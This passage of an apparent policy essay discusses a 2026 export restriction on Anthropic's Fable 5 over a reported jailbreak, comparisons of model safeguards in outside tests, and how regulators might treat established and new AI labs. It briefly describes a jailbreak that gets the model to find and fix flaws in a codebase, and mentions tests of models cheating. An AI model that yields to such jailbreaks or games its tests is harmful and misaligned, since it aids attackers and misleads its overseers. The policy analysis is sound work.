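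The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 that essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other companies' models could do the same work without a jailbreak, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5*).

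Judging each release separately makes sense when one company's models differ as much as Google's do in Gray Swan's cheating tests. It also lets a regulator stop a dangerous model from a lab with a good record. But in FAR.AI's tests, Fable 5's safeguards held up far better than Grok 4.5's. A regulator can justify treating a more capable model more strictly, since the same weakness gives attackers more help. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials reasoned this way.

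Nationality was also an odd basis for the restriction, because an American criminal can misuse a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Anthropic says it supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided the process is set out in law, open, fair and based on technical facts. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a process, but a rival or a member of the public would need the same protections to challenge a decision to allow a release.

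### A good lab, a bad lab and a new entrant

The three views of the labs would lead a regulator to treat these firms differently.

| View | Good lab | Bad lab | New entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab fails | Refuse permission for the most dangerous systems until it meets a fixed standard | Refuse on the same terms | Apply the same standard before it trains such a system |
| Judge each lab by its record | Inspect less often and approve routine releases faster | Restrict or suspend it until it improves | Start with narrow permission and widen it as a record builds up |
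| The least cautious lab decides | Hold it to a common minimum, however good its record | Bring it up to the minimum first, or stop it | Require the minimum from the start, and count the risk of adding another competitor |

People disagree most about how to treat the good lab. The practices of INPO and the bank supervisors suggest a workable compromise, in which a strong record earns lower costs or fewer inspections but never an exemption from the minimum standard. Someone who thinks every lab is unfit could accept the same design if the minimum were high enough. The good lab would then not yet get a licence for the most dangerous systems, though it would be closer to one than its rivals.

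A bad lab would face restrictions under all three views, but for different reasons, which affect how urgently a regulator would act. A regulator concerned with fairness might give the lab time to improve. A regulator who thinks the least cautious lab determines everyone's risk would deal with the bad lab first, and would also worry about labs abroad that they can't regulate.

A new firm has no record to judge, so British regulators let some new banks open under restrictions, including a tight cap on deposits, while the banks finish building their systems. An AI regulator could similarly limit a new lab's customers or the size of the models it trains. California does nearly the reverse, which is hard to defend on any of the three views. It exempts labs below $500 million in revenue from having to publish a safety framework, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales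 could train a model as dangerous as any other lab's without publishing one.
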